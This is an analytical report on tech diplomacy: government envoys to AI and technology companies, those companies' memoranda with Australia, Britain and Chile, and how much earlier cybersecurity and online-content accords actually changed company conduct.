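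Grottola's thesis, *Tech Diplomacy as Experimentalist Governance* (2025), is the most detailed academic study of the Swiss case. It uses interviews and observation to compare the Swiss case with Denmark's, and treats both as experiments in how states can govern together with private companies. Grottola examines why governments take up tech diplomacy and how they organise it, but not whether any company then behaved differently, which researchers have mostly not studied.

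Eggeling found that Brazil assigns tech diplomacy to its San Francisco consulate as a special area of focus instead of running a separate tech embassy. Eugenio Garcia, Brazil's tech diplomat there, defines tech diplomacy as dialogue and negotiation on digital policy among states, companies, civil society and others. That definition is broad enough for a diplomat to raise almost any topic, including AI risk, but it provides no particular reason to press that one.

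Brazil's best-known success with an American technology company came through a court rather than diplomacy. In August 2024 its Supreme Court blocked the social network X, which had refused to name a legal representative in the country and to remove certain accounts. X complied, paid its fines and came back in October. The dispute had nothing to do with AI risk, but it's hard to think of any consulate that has obtained as much from a company in six weeks.

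### The Rome Call

The Holy See got two of the largest technology companies to sign a text on AI before most governments had tried, although it has a negligible consumer market and does not regulate technology. In February 2020 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft and IBM signed it, together with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government minister.

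The signatories endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The Call has no procedure for checking whether signatories follow them, and it does not ask for information about dangerous systems.

The Rome Call for AI Ethics did not require Microsoft to change its position on anything. The document's principles almost entirely overlap with the six that the company had published in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. The Holy See may still have helped by bringing these ideas to people who would never read a corporate policy document. After that, the Rome Call mainly gained more signatures, from Cisco in 2024 and from leaders of other religions at a meeting in Hiroshima that summer.

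### Market, law, rank or expertise?

Testifying under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry in March 2026, Verdier described how Google responded to newspapers that wanted it to pay for the articles it displayed in Google News (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 2*, 2026). He said that Spain legislated first and Google closed the service there, and that Google hinted it would do the same in Germany when Germany considered something similar. By his account, Google began to pay after the EU adopted its copyright directive. Verdier attributed the difference to the size of the European market, which he considered too big for Google to leave.

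Verdier had the order wrong. Germany's law took effect in August 2013, before Spain passed the law that led Google to close Google News there in late 2014. He also leaves out that Google at first refused to pay French publishers even after the directive, and that France's competition authority ordered it to negotiate and in 2021 fined it 500 million euros for not doing so in good faith. Spain's market was too small for its law to make Google pay, while the EU had a large enough market and a French authority willing to enforce the law. Envoys played no part in either Verdier's account or the corrected one.

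The same combination should give Europe some hold over AI developers. The Decoder, a German AI news site, argues that Europe has a little leverage because OpenAI and Anthropic need European revenue to pay for training and data centres. But an AI company's threat to leave is stronger than Google's was with Google News, because Spanish readers could still go to newspaper websites directly, while a country that loses the best AI models may have nothing as good to turn to.

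Law also works only as long as governments dare to apply it. Verdier visited Dublin several times and found the large technology companies calmly preparing separate terms of use for Europe and the United States, a sign that regulation was working. Then, by Verdier's account, JD Vance threatened that the United States would leave NATO if the EU fined an American social network. Verdier doubted that it would leave, but was no longer sure that the EU's rules would hold.

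High-ranking officials do get meetings. Flaherty's *EU opens Silicon Valley office to take on US tech* reported that Commissioner Thierry Breton, who was inaugurating the San Francisco office, was due to see the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic in a single day. In April 2026 Commissioner Michael McGrath came for talks with executives including OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Gript, an Irish outlet hostile to EU regulation. Those talks were mostly about consumer protection and children on social media, though McGrath was also due to discuss AI safety with Anthropic. Their rank matters to these companies because commissioners propose and enforce laws. As ambassador, Chappaz kept much of the prestige of a former minister but had given up a minister's powers.

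Envoys' technical skill has achieved less than one might expect. Verdier had founded companies and run the French state's digital directorate, which made him about as well qualified as any envoy has been, but he still obtained only texts and networks. Expertise probably matters more for receiving information than for obtaining promises. Verdier told the inquiry about ministerial IT departments that had nearly a thousand staff but only two developers, and argued that an organisation that can no longer build software no longer knows how to buy it. A foreign ministry in that position could ask a developer for its safety test results but would not know which test was missing.

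Of the four, I would rank law backed by a large market first for changing what companies do, and expertise first for learning from them, though there is much less evidence for the second ranking.

### Offices or coalitions

This is bad news for small states, which have neither the market nor many experts. One option is to act through groups instead of competing for attention in California, since a company can ignore one consulate more easily than a bloc whose members will all adopt the same rule. The practical case for an office has also weakened, since Ittelson and Rauchbauer found that contact between governments and companies had moved online and spread to other places since 2018. Even the EU rents its space there from the Irish consulate.

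Coalitions take time to build, and large ones produce complicated texts. When Verdier started in 2018, other Europeans found French talk of digital sovereignty arrogant, and some changed their minds only years later, partly because of President Trump. Verdier also complained that the EU's AI Act runs to 450 pages that nobody can explain any more, and blamed lobbyists who had learned to win by adding complexity.

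Governments can also agree quickly as a group when they are only making a request. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. This call for binding rules goes further than any single envoy has publicly gone with a company, but it does not bind developers until the governments legislate.

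Small coalitions for sharing information may produce results sooner. In May 2026 Australia and Britain signed a memorandum under which their AI institutes aim to exchange information on emerging AI capabilities and risks (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security*, 2026). Britain already tests frontier models, so Australia could learn about their dangers without posting an envoy to Palo Alto. How much it learns will depend on what the developers allow the British testers to pass on.

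## What do AI companies' own foreign-policy teams seek and offer?

AI companies' foreign-policy teams usually have more to offer than the envoys governments send to the companies. The teams can promise data centres, free software and training for civil servants, and in return they want customers, electricity and a say in the rules. Some of their agreements with governments also cover safety, usually in looser wording than the most precise business terms.

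### Microsoft's example

Microsoft was practising this kind of diplomacy before the AI developers were. By 2020 it had a representation office at the UN in New York, according to the American security magazine War on the Rocks. Secretary-General António Guterres announced the post of UN technology envoy in his plan for digital cooperation in June 2020, so the magazine gives Microsoft too much credit when it treats the post, created in 2022, as a response to the company's office.

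In *Fieldnotes From Brussels*, Eggeling (2024) finds that technology companies copy how diplomats organise work and events, which institutions and norms they adopt, how they communicate in public, and the professional infrastructure they build. In November 2023, for example, Microsoft's government affairs office in Brussels, close to both the Commission and the Parliament, hosted a talk on the book *Digital Empires*. Eggeling writes that the guests discussed how the struggle over world order had become a struggle over digital infrastructure, much as ministers might have done.

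Companies do this while trying to influence European regulation, and the format helps them because an official who would be careful about meeting a lobbyist can attend a talk on world order without hesitation. Eggeling offers the idea tentatively and points out that mimesis can mean honest emulation as well as fakery. Ordinary lobbying also continues. Big technology firms raised their Brussels lobbying budgets from 97 million to 113 million euros in two years, and Microsoft accounted for 7 million of that in 2023.

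Berlin Policy Journal is harsher about the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, where technology executives mix with academics and Western security officials. The journal argues that the forum, which looks like an international organisation, is really about "pacifying regulators". But the case also counts in regulators' favour, because the European Commission had pushed the firms into their commitments.

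Jovan Kurbalija of Diplo predicts what a company's diplomats will care about from its sources of income. At a book launch reported in Digital Watch's *Tech Diplomacy* (2024), he used this approach to explain why Microsoft takes part in cybersecurity negotiations and why Google and Meta are so present in Brussels. AI developers earn money from people who use their models and spend it on computing power, so by the same reasoning their diplomats are likely to seek users and data centres.

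### The teams in late 2026

OpenAI's team fits that prediction closely. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025) reported that George Osborne would run OpenAI for Countries from London and work with governments on AI infrastructure. The next month he was in Davos, pitching a plan for governments to build more data centres and use more AI in education, health and disaster preparedness, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* argues that countries that adopt AI early will be ahead economically and socially. That may well be true, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest in making the argument because it sells AI subscriptions.

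The resulting deals vary. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus, and Abu Dhabi signed four deals in November covering permits and investments, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026). Osborne has also courted Canada for data centres.

Anthropic assembled most of its senior foreign-policy team in about a month. According to Dastin, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, named global affairs chief on 4 August 2026, reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and came from the independent trust meant to hold Anthropic to its public-benefit mission. Later that month, Jeffrey Bleich, a former US ambassador to Australia, moved from general counsel to special ambassador for international affairs, according to 杨 in *Anthropic加速IPO筹备*, a Chinese-language report that cites Bloomberg. On 1 September, Matt Clifford, who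 had advised two British prime ministers on AI, took charge of government affairs outside North America.

In August 2025, Anthropic set up a council of eleven former senators and senior security officials to help it support the US government and "closely allied democracies" (Anthropic, 2025). Its diplomacy is therefore aligned with the United States and its allies. Other governments can expect a different reception, and even allied governments are dealing with a company subject to US government orders.

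Google DeepMind has had less of a foreign-policy team to build because its parent, Google, already had a large government-relations staff and a Brussels lobbying budget of 5.5 million euros in 2023. Google DeepMind signed its own memorandum with the British government in December 2025. According to Kurbalija, the Chinese company Huawei, which makes AI models as well as telecoms equipment, concentrates on the standards bodies in Geneva. Chinese developers that publish their models for anyone to download need diplomats less, since a ministry can run such a model without signing anything. But without an agreement, nobody at the company has promised to warn the ministry about problems.

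### Australia's memorandum, clause by clause

The text of Anthropic's memorandum with Australia, which the Australian Government (2026) published, has nine working clauses.

| Clause | Subject | What Anthropic offers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Safety institutes | Technical exchanges and collaborations on capabilities and risks |
| 2.2 | Local presence and research, including safety research | To explore opportunities |
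| 3.1 | Economic effects of AI | Data from its Economic Index |
| 3.2 | Energy | Support in principle for more supply, and talks on planning |
| 3.3 | Data centres | To align its Australian operations with the government's expectations |
| 4.1 | Infrastructure | Help in forecasting what frontier AI will need |
| 5.1 | Startups, education and skills | Support, possibly through two national bodies |
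| 5.2 | Local industry and workers | Steps towards access to its infrastructure, and support for skills |
| 5.3 | Public service | To explore uses of AI and help build skills |

Anthropic's firmest promise in the memorandum is about data centres. Clause 3.3 says it "will align" its operations with a published standard, so an outsider could check whether it had. The safety clause has no verb of its own and falls under an introductory line in which both parties "intend to cooperate". It does not provide for testing before release or notice of incidents, and it sets no dates. No part of the memorandum is intended to have legal effect.

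Australia's result looks better than any tech envoy's because Anthropic promised to share findings and join evaluations. Those promises come from Anthropic's own announcement (Anthropic, 2026), and the minister did not sign them. Anthropic may keep them anyway, but if it doesn't, Australia can point only to a press release.

The officials seem to have known that the text was thin. Their briefing for ministers described it as a kind of "head agreement", which departments might follow with detailed arrangements on subjects such as AI safety, according to papers released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). On 13 March a senior official sent round an updated draft with a confidentiality deed. A deed normally has legal force, so if the parties signed it, secrecy may be the enforceable part of the relationship. No developer is likely to hand over unpublished test results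 without such protection, so the deed isn't necessarily bad for safety, but it does mean that outsiders may never learn whether Anthropic passed on anything useful.

Australia offered Anthropic talks on energy planning, openings in the public service, and a public welcome from the prime minister. The memorandum rules out preferential treatment in procurement, grants and regulation. Officials also consulted Anthropic on the data-centre standard and on 12 March, eleven days before publication, promised to send it the draft. Anthropic's chance to comment on the standard makes clause 3.3 look like less of a concession, though governments often consult the firms that a standard will cover and there is nothing improper about it.

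Anthropic's side of the exchange included 3 million Australian dollars in credits for four research institutions to use its models. The credits will benefit scientists working on rare genetic diseases. They cost the company less than the same sum in cash would, and some of the researchers will probably still be customers when the credits run out.

### Britain, Chile and the question of who signs

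Britain's texts are slightly better on safety, probably because its AI Security Institute already worked with both companies. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has a section on technical information exchange, which "may include" a new programme for sharing such information with the institute. This clause is the closest the three texts come to an arrangement for passing on warnings. The business sections cover more topics, including AI tools in justice, defence and education, and a possible role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones, which the government has designated for data centres.

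The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) makes only one safety commitment, which is to "continue" the parties' research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The wording implies that this work had already begun. The rest of the memorandum covers public services, scientific research, supply chains and startups.

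A business project followed each memorandum. According to Anthropic, the department that signed with it chose the company to help build an assistant for the government's website, starting with help for jobseekers. OpenAI announced a British data-centre project in which it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 advanced chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later, according to its *Introducing Stargate UK*. Both memoranda are neutral on future purchases, and Anthropic may have been the best bidder for the jobs assistant. Still, each company presented its project as the next step after the memorandum.

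A follow-up in October 2026 had a clearer link to safety. Britain announced a biosecurity laboratory with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, £100 million in public money and up to £200 million in technology credits, according to Radar Digital's *UK announces £600 million for AI and biosecurity*. If the laboratory helps defenders against engineered diseases, it could be worth more than any clause quoted above. Like Australia's research grants, the credits are for the companies' own products. A laboratory that depends on those products would be in an awkward position if it found that they were part of the danger.

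OpenAI's memorandum with Chile, signed in November 2026, contains the least. OpenAI and the science ministry will explore using AI for the ministry's paperwork, train civil servants to use it safely and offer mentoring to startups. Constantin reported that a joint team will work out the details later and that neither side has promised to invest or buy anything. "Safely" here refers to how people use the tool, not to what the model itself might do. The US Commerce Department supports the deal through a programme for exporting American AI, of which OpenAI describes itself as an anchor partner, so Chile is also dealing indirectly with American trade policy.

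How much an agreement covers safety seems to depend on which part of the government signs it. Ministries of science, industry and education sign agreements about AI adoption and growth. Rwanda's three-year memorandum with Anthropic covers health, schools and public-sector developers, and Iceland's agreement is about teachers. But Japan's AI Safety Institute signed an agreement on AI safety with Anthropic in October 2025 (Werner, 2025, *Anthropic Expands Global Public-Sector Footprint*). Australia's memorandum with Britain, which centres on their two institutes, covers sharing good practice in testing, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A government that wants to learn about dangerous models would probably do better to have its testers negotiate than its industry minister.

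### From the ministry to the company

Casper Klynge, Denmark's first tech ambassador, left in 2020 to run Microsoft's European government affairs from Brussels. Supporters of such moves think they build shared understanding, since a former diplomat can explain a foreign ministry's needs and worries to executives. Critics see them as capture, because a diplomat who might want a job at a company has a reason to go easy on it, and one who takes the job brings detailed knowledge of the government's position.

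Klynge's case supports either view. As ambassador he found Microsoft's president easy to reach, and a cooperative company will naturally get on well with an envoy. Denmark doesn't seem to have gained much from the relationship, since none of the three changes in company conduct that the ambassador's office later listed came from Microsoft.

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic is better documented. Clifford wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and the government's memorandum with OpenAI is meant to serve that plan's infrastructure goals. He intended to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, while working for Anthropic. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards.

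The arrangement lasted less than a week. On 4 September the chair of Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister, asking what assessment the government had made and what would prevent commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic through ARIA (*Correspondence from Chair to Minister for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 7 September Clifford announced that he would step down from ARIA so that the new job would not become a distraction. *The Guardian* reported that MPs had forced him out. Anthropic had said there was no conflict (Figueiredo, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*, 2026).

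MPs asked about Clifford holding two posts at once, but people who fear regulatory capture worry about his move to Anthropic itself, which went ahead. Penfrat (2026), a digital rights campaigner in Brussels, called the move a "beautiful revolving door". Clifford knows how British ministers think about AI and which of their concerns they would trade away. He also helped to prepare the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, so he has asked Anthropic's competitors for safety commitments and knows why governments want them.

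Cuéllar's appointment raises a similar question about legislation. He co-led a study that influenced SB 53, California's reporting law for AI developers, and now works for a company that the law covers, according to Dastin. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, so it was hardly hiring an opponent to silence him. To tell understanding from capture, observers would need to see whether Anthropic tells governments more about its models' risks than it did before these appointments, and three or four months is too short a time to judge.

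### Should governments receive companies as they receive states?

Governments were treating technology companies as diplomatic counterparts before Denmark made the practice official. When Bill Gates visited India in 2002, the prime minister received him as if he were a head of state, and Gates announced a $400 million investment (Pigman 2023, *Big Government meets Big Tech*).

Supporters of diplomacy with technology companies say that it recognises power the companies already have. Anders Samuelsen, the Danish minister who created the tech ambassador's post, called the technology giants "a new kind of nation", according to Oxford Political Review. War on the Rocks lists three ways in which they behave like nations: they conduct diplomacy, take part in armed conflicts, and own the networks through which states deal with each other. Microsoft, for example, took part in the war in Ukraine by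 helping to protect the country from cyberattacks in 2022. A small country does not reduce such a company's power by refusing on principle to talk to it.

The critics' best point concerns accountability. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. Norway later occupied part of the island's east coast, and in 1933 an international court ruled that Ihlen's spoken assurance had bound his country. If Osborne or Cuéllar gave a foreign minister a similar assurance about an AI model, it would not be binding under international law, and voters could not remove either of them for breaking it.

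I think the critics are right about accountability but overstate the importance of protocol. Australia's prime minister received Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the government remained as free to regulate the company as before. Amodei himself has called for binding legislation on frontier AI. However, ministers can leave a signing ceremony with a document that looks like a treaty but requires far less.

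Governments could instead ask companies to report accidents, as they already ask each other to do. A convention adopted in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, requires a state to notify others without delay of a nuclear accident that could affect them. Cuéllar, who has co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation, has the background to see the parallel. Australia's memorandum and Britain's two do not require Anthropic or OpenAI to report an accident with a model.

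## What did the cybersecurity accords change?

Governments and companies have been signing cybersecurity accords since 2018. Most of the accords led to few changes that anyone can check. The two exceptions are that about a hundred technology companies published procedures for receiving reports of flaws in their products, and the big video platforms learned to block copies of a terrorist's livestream within hours. Companies and security agencies also warn each other about hackers every day, but mostly through channels that did not come from the accords.

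### Microsoft's proposal for a treaty

In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called on governments to negotiate a "Digital Geneva Convention". The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in wartime, and Smith wanted a counterpart to protect them from state hackers in peacetime. Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) proposed that governments promise not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure, not to hack for commercial secrets, and to report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling them. An independent body, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. Technology companies would act as a neutral "Digital Switzerland", defending all customers and refusing to help attack any of them.

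Microsoft's request for binding rules was unusual for a company, although nearly all of the rules would have bound governments. The rule on flaws would also have helped Microsoft directly. Three months later, the WannaCry attack spread around the world through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had found and kept secret until someone stole the tool that exploited it.

Governments did not take up Smith's proposal for a treaty, partly because they already disagreed about whether one was needed. Russia had been pressing the UN for a treaty on information weapons since 1998, and Western governments had resisted, arguing that existing international law already covered cyberspace (Broeders and van den Berg, *Governing Cyberspace*, 2020). From 2004 the UN convened groups of government experts instead. These groups agreed on a set of non-binding norms in 2015, but in 2017, the year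 of Smith's proposal, they could not agree on even a non-binding report.

Officials gave more practical reasons that December, when Microsoft presented the proposal at the Internet Governance Forum in Geneva. Tobias Feakin, Australia's cyber ambassador, warned that negotiations could last a decade while technology moved on and attackers exploited the gaps, according to Ermert (2017), in *A Digital Geneva Convention*. Ben Hiller of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe considered a treaty desirable in the long run but said officials had no time to pursue one. Bangladesh's information technology minister, however, thought the initiative could be a start. The proposal's backers also wrote, in the World Economic Forum's *Why we urgently need a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), that a binding agreement would probably take decades.

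Lawyers objected that Smith had described cyberspace as having no rules when it already had many. *The Digital Geneva Convention* (2019), a legal critique, welcomed the proposal as a contribution to the debate but found that it overlooked existing international mechanisms for establishing who was behind an attack. Tomáš Minárik, a researcher quoted by the journalist Aaron Boyd, preferred gradual progress on narrower goals and thought campaigning for a universal convention was counterproductive.

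Governments probably did not adopt the convention mainly because it would have required them to limit weapons they had paid for, though diplomats had little cause to say so. By Microsoft's count, more than 30 governments already had offensive cyber capabilities. By late 2018 Smith was calling the convention a long-term aspiration.

### A pledge among companies

The part of Smith's plan that needed no government went ahead in April 2018, when 34 companies, including Microsoft, Facebook and Cisco, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. According to the National Law Review's *Tech & Security Companies Sign Cybersecurity Tech Accord* (2018), they promised to protect all their customers everywhere, refuse to help governments launch cyberattacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises", give users and developers the means to defend themselves, and work together on security flaws and threats. They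 also agreed to report publicly on their progress.

In *Private Companies Take the Lead on Cyber Security* (War on the Rocks, 2018), Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment attributed the accord's timing partly to companies' financial losses. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks had cost companies billions of dollars in 2017, and FedEx and the shipping firm Maersk reportedly lost about $300 million each. The accord also answered critics who had asked why Microsoft wanted rules for states but not for industry, and later why no other company was making the same case.

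Google, Apple and Amazon did not sign the Cybersecurity Tech Accord at its launch, according to The Hill's *Tech giants sign pledge not to aid government cyberattacks*. No company from the countries most often blamed for cyberattacks signed then either, according to the Benton Institute's *Tech Firms Sign 'Digital Geneva Accord' Not to Aid Governments in Cyberwar*. Membership grew to 144 by 2020 and then levelled off. The accord had 150 signatories in 2026, 60 percent of them in North America and 5 percent in Asia and the Pacific, according to its eighth annual report.

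The promise not to help governments attack is the boldest of the four, but Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez point out in a chapter of *Governing Cyberspace* that it covers citizens and enterprises, not other states. A signatory could help its own government break into a foreign ministry without violating the promise. Outsiders also can't check whether signatories keep it. In the section on this promise in the 2026 report, the accord's secretariat describes its contributions to international consultations on spyware and mentions no case of a signatory turning a government down, though such refusals may well happen in secret. In 2018, Maurer had suggested checking whether companies wrote the promise into their contracts and terms of service, a better measure because customers could then have sued over it.

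The signatories kept their promise to report every year. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's secretariat counted 36 blog posts, 19 training webinars and 43 statements and consultation responses over five years in *Building a Voice for Peace and Security Online* (2023). Like the Danish embassy's count of its own cables, these figures measure staff activity.

The clearest change in company conduct was in vulnerability disclosure. A disclosure policy sets out whom outside researchers should contact about a flaw and how the company will respond, so that it can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. By the accord's third anniversary in 2021, more than 100 signatories had published one, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Reflecting on the journey, charting our way ahead*. That was roughly two-thirds of the membership. Microsoft and the other large firms had accepted reports from outside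 researchers for years, so the accord probably made the most difference to smaller companies that had never considered doing so.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 went further by requiring makers of digital products to have a disclosure policy. It also requires them, from September 2026, to report any flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Defenders of informal diplomacy hope for this kind of progress from voluntary practice to law. But the accord deserves only a small part of the credit, because an international standard for handling reports of flaws had existed since 2014.

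The signatories had less success with governments. According to the 2023 report, members of the UN's working group on cybersecurity repeatedly kept the accord and other industry representatives out of its formal sessions. That year the secretariat began to publish a "thermometer" of cyber conflict and set it at 100 degrees, the boiling point. The 2026 reading was lower, at 95, only because the secretariat had changed the scale, and it described the situation as worse in the accompanying text.

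### The Paris Call

In November 2018, President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a single text endorsed by both states and companies. Its nine principles include commitments to work together to prevent election interference, protect the internet's basic infrastructure and stop private firms from hacking back at their attackers, according to the Council of Europe's *Paris Call on Cyberspace*. Microsoft, which by then had former diplomats on its staff, helped the French government plan it.

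Fifty-one states signed the Paris Call at its launch, along with more than 130 companies and 90 universities and non-governmental organisations. The Arms Control Association's *France Calls for Global Cybersecurity* reported that the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel did not sign. The agreement therefore lacked most of the governments with the strongest offensive capabilities. By early 2021 it had 79 states and 688 companies. The United States joined later that year, and the Paris Peace Forum announced this as a success, although joining did not require American agencies to change what they did.

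The most useful assessment is the German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*, a brief from early 2021. The fund produced it with Microsoft, one of the Call's main promoters, which makes its criticism more credible. According to the brief, compliance with the principles is voluntary and unmonitored, and there is no tool for tracking whether signatories change their behavior over time. The fund recommended a liaison office that could first collect information about signatories' projects and later assess whether they complied with the Call.

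France set up six working groups in 2021, and the Tech Accord helped chair the one on bringing companies and civil society into UN talks. Two years later, the Tech Accord's secretariat was still complaining of being excluded.

French diplomacy had more success among states. In 2020 about 40 countries supported a French-led plan for a permanent UN programme on state behaviour in cyberspace. The UN has since created a permanent body on the subject, which was due to hold its first official meeting in July 2026. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Governments could have agreed to create this body without any company's signature.

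One of the nine principles aims to stop the spread of malicious software. Britain and France later started a separate initiative on commercial spyware, the Pall Mall Process, and in 2025 issued a code of practice for governments. A Ukrainian study cited in the Tech Accord's 2026 report found little evidence that any country backing the code had changed its behaviour. Spyware companies were still present or had infrastructure in seven of those countries, including France.

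### Terrorist videos

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours. Two months later Macron and Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and online platforms promised to act against terrorist and violent extremist content.

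Seventeen states, the European Commission and eight online services, including Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Microsoft, supported the Call from the start. The United States declined, citing freedom of expression, and joined in 2021. The companies promised to reduce the risk of livestreamed attacks and to publish regular reports. They and the governments also promised to develop a way to respond quickly to the next attack. The Call had no legal force, but this last promise was concrete enough for people to build something from it.

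Technology companies set up a crisis protocol through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body that Berlin Policy Journal accused of existing to pacify regulators. When an attacker's video appears on one platform, its staff alert the others and add a digital fingerprint of the file, called a hash, to a shared database. The other members' systems then check for matching uploads, and staff tell the governments concerned. The forum first used the protocol in October 2019, when a gunman attacked a synagogue in the German city of Halle and streamed the attack on the video site Twitch.

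The results have been good within the group but poor outside it. When a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Twitch cut off the stream less than two minutes after the shooting began, and the forum activated its protocol. But a copy on Streamable, a much smaller site, received more than three million views before the site removed it.

The Call deserves some of the credit. Facebook announced stricter rules for livestreaming on the eve of the Paris meeting, and the forum became an independent organisation that September and took on the crisis work. But companies were under other pressure too. Within weeks of the attack, Australia had passed a law that could cost a platform up to a tenth of its annual turnover for leaving such videos online. The European Commission had proposed in 2018 to require removal within an hour, a rule the EU enacted in 2021. The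 horror of the attack may have mattered just as much.

### Fakes in elections

The Munich accord of February 2024 was narrower still. It dealt with convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates or mislead voters about how to vote. Technology companies presented it at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of ministers, officials and executives, in a year when more than 40 countries were holding elections. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 27 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok and X.

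The eight commitments are less firm than they sound. The full text, the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), commits signatories to "seeking to detect" deceptive content on their platforms and "exploring pathways" to share technical signals about it. It excludes models meant mainly for business customers. The commitments ran only "through 2024", and so ended about eight weeks after the American presidential election. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, called them "entirely unenforceable" when they appeared.

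A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the 27 signatories had done. They had three chances to report: a written request from Senator Mark Warner, a progress update on the accord's website, and a request from the center. The report found that 85 percent gave Warner some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two channels, with 12 answering the center. Across all three, companies addressed about two-thirds of their commitments on average. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research responded every time.

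*How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (Brennan Center, 2025) rates companies on their own accounts, which the researchers took as true because they could not verify them. Most of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had filed no report. A company may therefore have been rated poorly despite good work, or rated well because of a well-written letter. The study measures openness, which was itself one of the eight promises. It also suggests that companies pay attention to who is asking, since a senator who chaired the Intelligence Committee got answers from nearly twice as many of them as a non-profit did.

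The accord probably changed little about what companies did about fakes. Meta had announced labels for AI-generated political advertisements in November 2023, and Microsoft had published election commitments before the Munich meeting. The signatories speak in the text of continuing to build on existing efforts.

The 2024 accord had no successor. In March 2026 Warner wrote to the industry again, this time with a list of specific measures, and described the accord as useful but incomplete and voluntary, according to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*. In June, 24 civil society groups asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to it in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026). By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published their own election plans, but Microsoft seemed to have no update for the new cycle and xAI no clear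 election policy, according to Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). The plans overlap a good deal, but each company can change its own at any time.

Unlike the Munich accord, the Christchurch Call produced a working procedure. One difference is that a terrorist's video is a single known file that a computer can recognise, and everyone involved agrees that it should come down, while companies have to judge election fakes case by case. An election fake may also come from a lawful campaign that regards it as satire.

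### How warnings about hackers travel

A few hours before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft analysts spotted new malware designed to wipe Ukrainian government computers. They told the Ukrainian authorities, and within about three hours the company had updated its antivirus software to catch it. A White House official then asked Microsoft to pass the details to the Baltic states, Poland and other European governments in case the attack spread. The information was not public, and the recipients got it in time to use it. Microsoft had signed the Tech Accord and the Paris Call, but it had been giving governments such warnings for years before either existed.

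Routine exchanges are far more frequent. For example, a bank's security team might notice malware contacting an unfamiliar internet address. The team records the address and a hash of the malware file in a standard format such as STIX, which other companies' software can read, and sends them to the industry's information-sharing centre. The centre can remove the bank's name and pass the rest to its members, whose systems begin blocking the address, often before anyone has read the message. American industries have run such centres since the late 1990s, after a presidential directive encouraged them, and government agencies also send and receive information through them.

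Four conditions make this work, and the first is a shared adversary. Rival banks gain little from a theft at a competitor because the same thieves will try them next, and a warning about a hacker doesn't make the company that sends it look bad.

People also deal with each other repeatedly, so they learn who sends reliable warnings and who leaks them. Since 2008 Microsoft has given selected security firms early details of flaws in its software, so that they can prepare defences before it publishes a fix. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, from the programme for breaking the confidentiality agreement. The firm lost access to future warnings, a penalty Microsoft could impose without going to court.

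Standard formats reduce the effort of sending each warning, and legal protection removes much of the risk. Under the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a company that shares technical signs of an attack in the prescribed way is protected from lawsuits over the sharing and from antitrust claims. The government must keep the information out of public-records releases and generally cannot use it to punish the sender. Congress allowed the law to lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it that November with a short extension.

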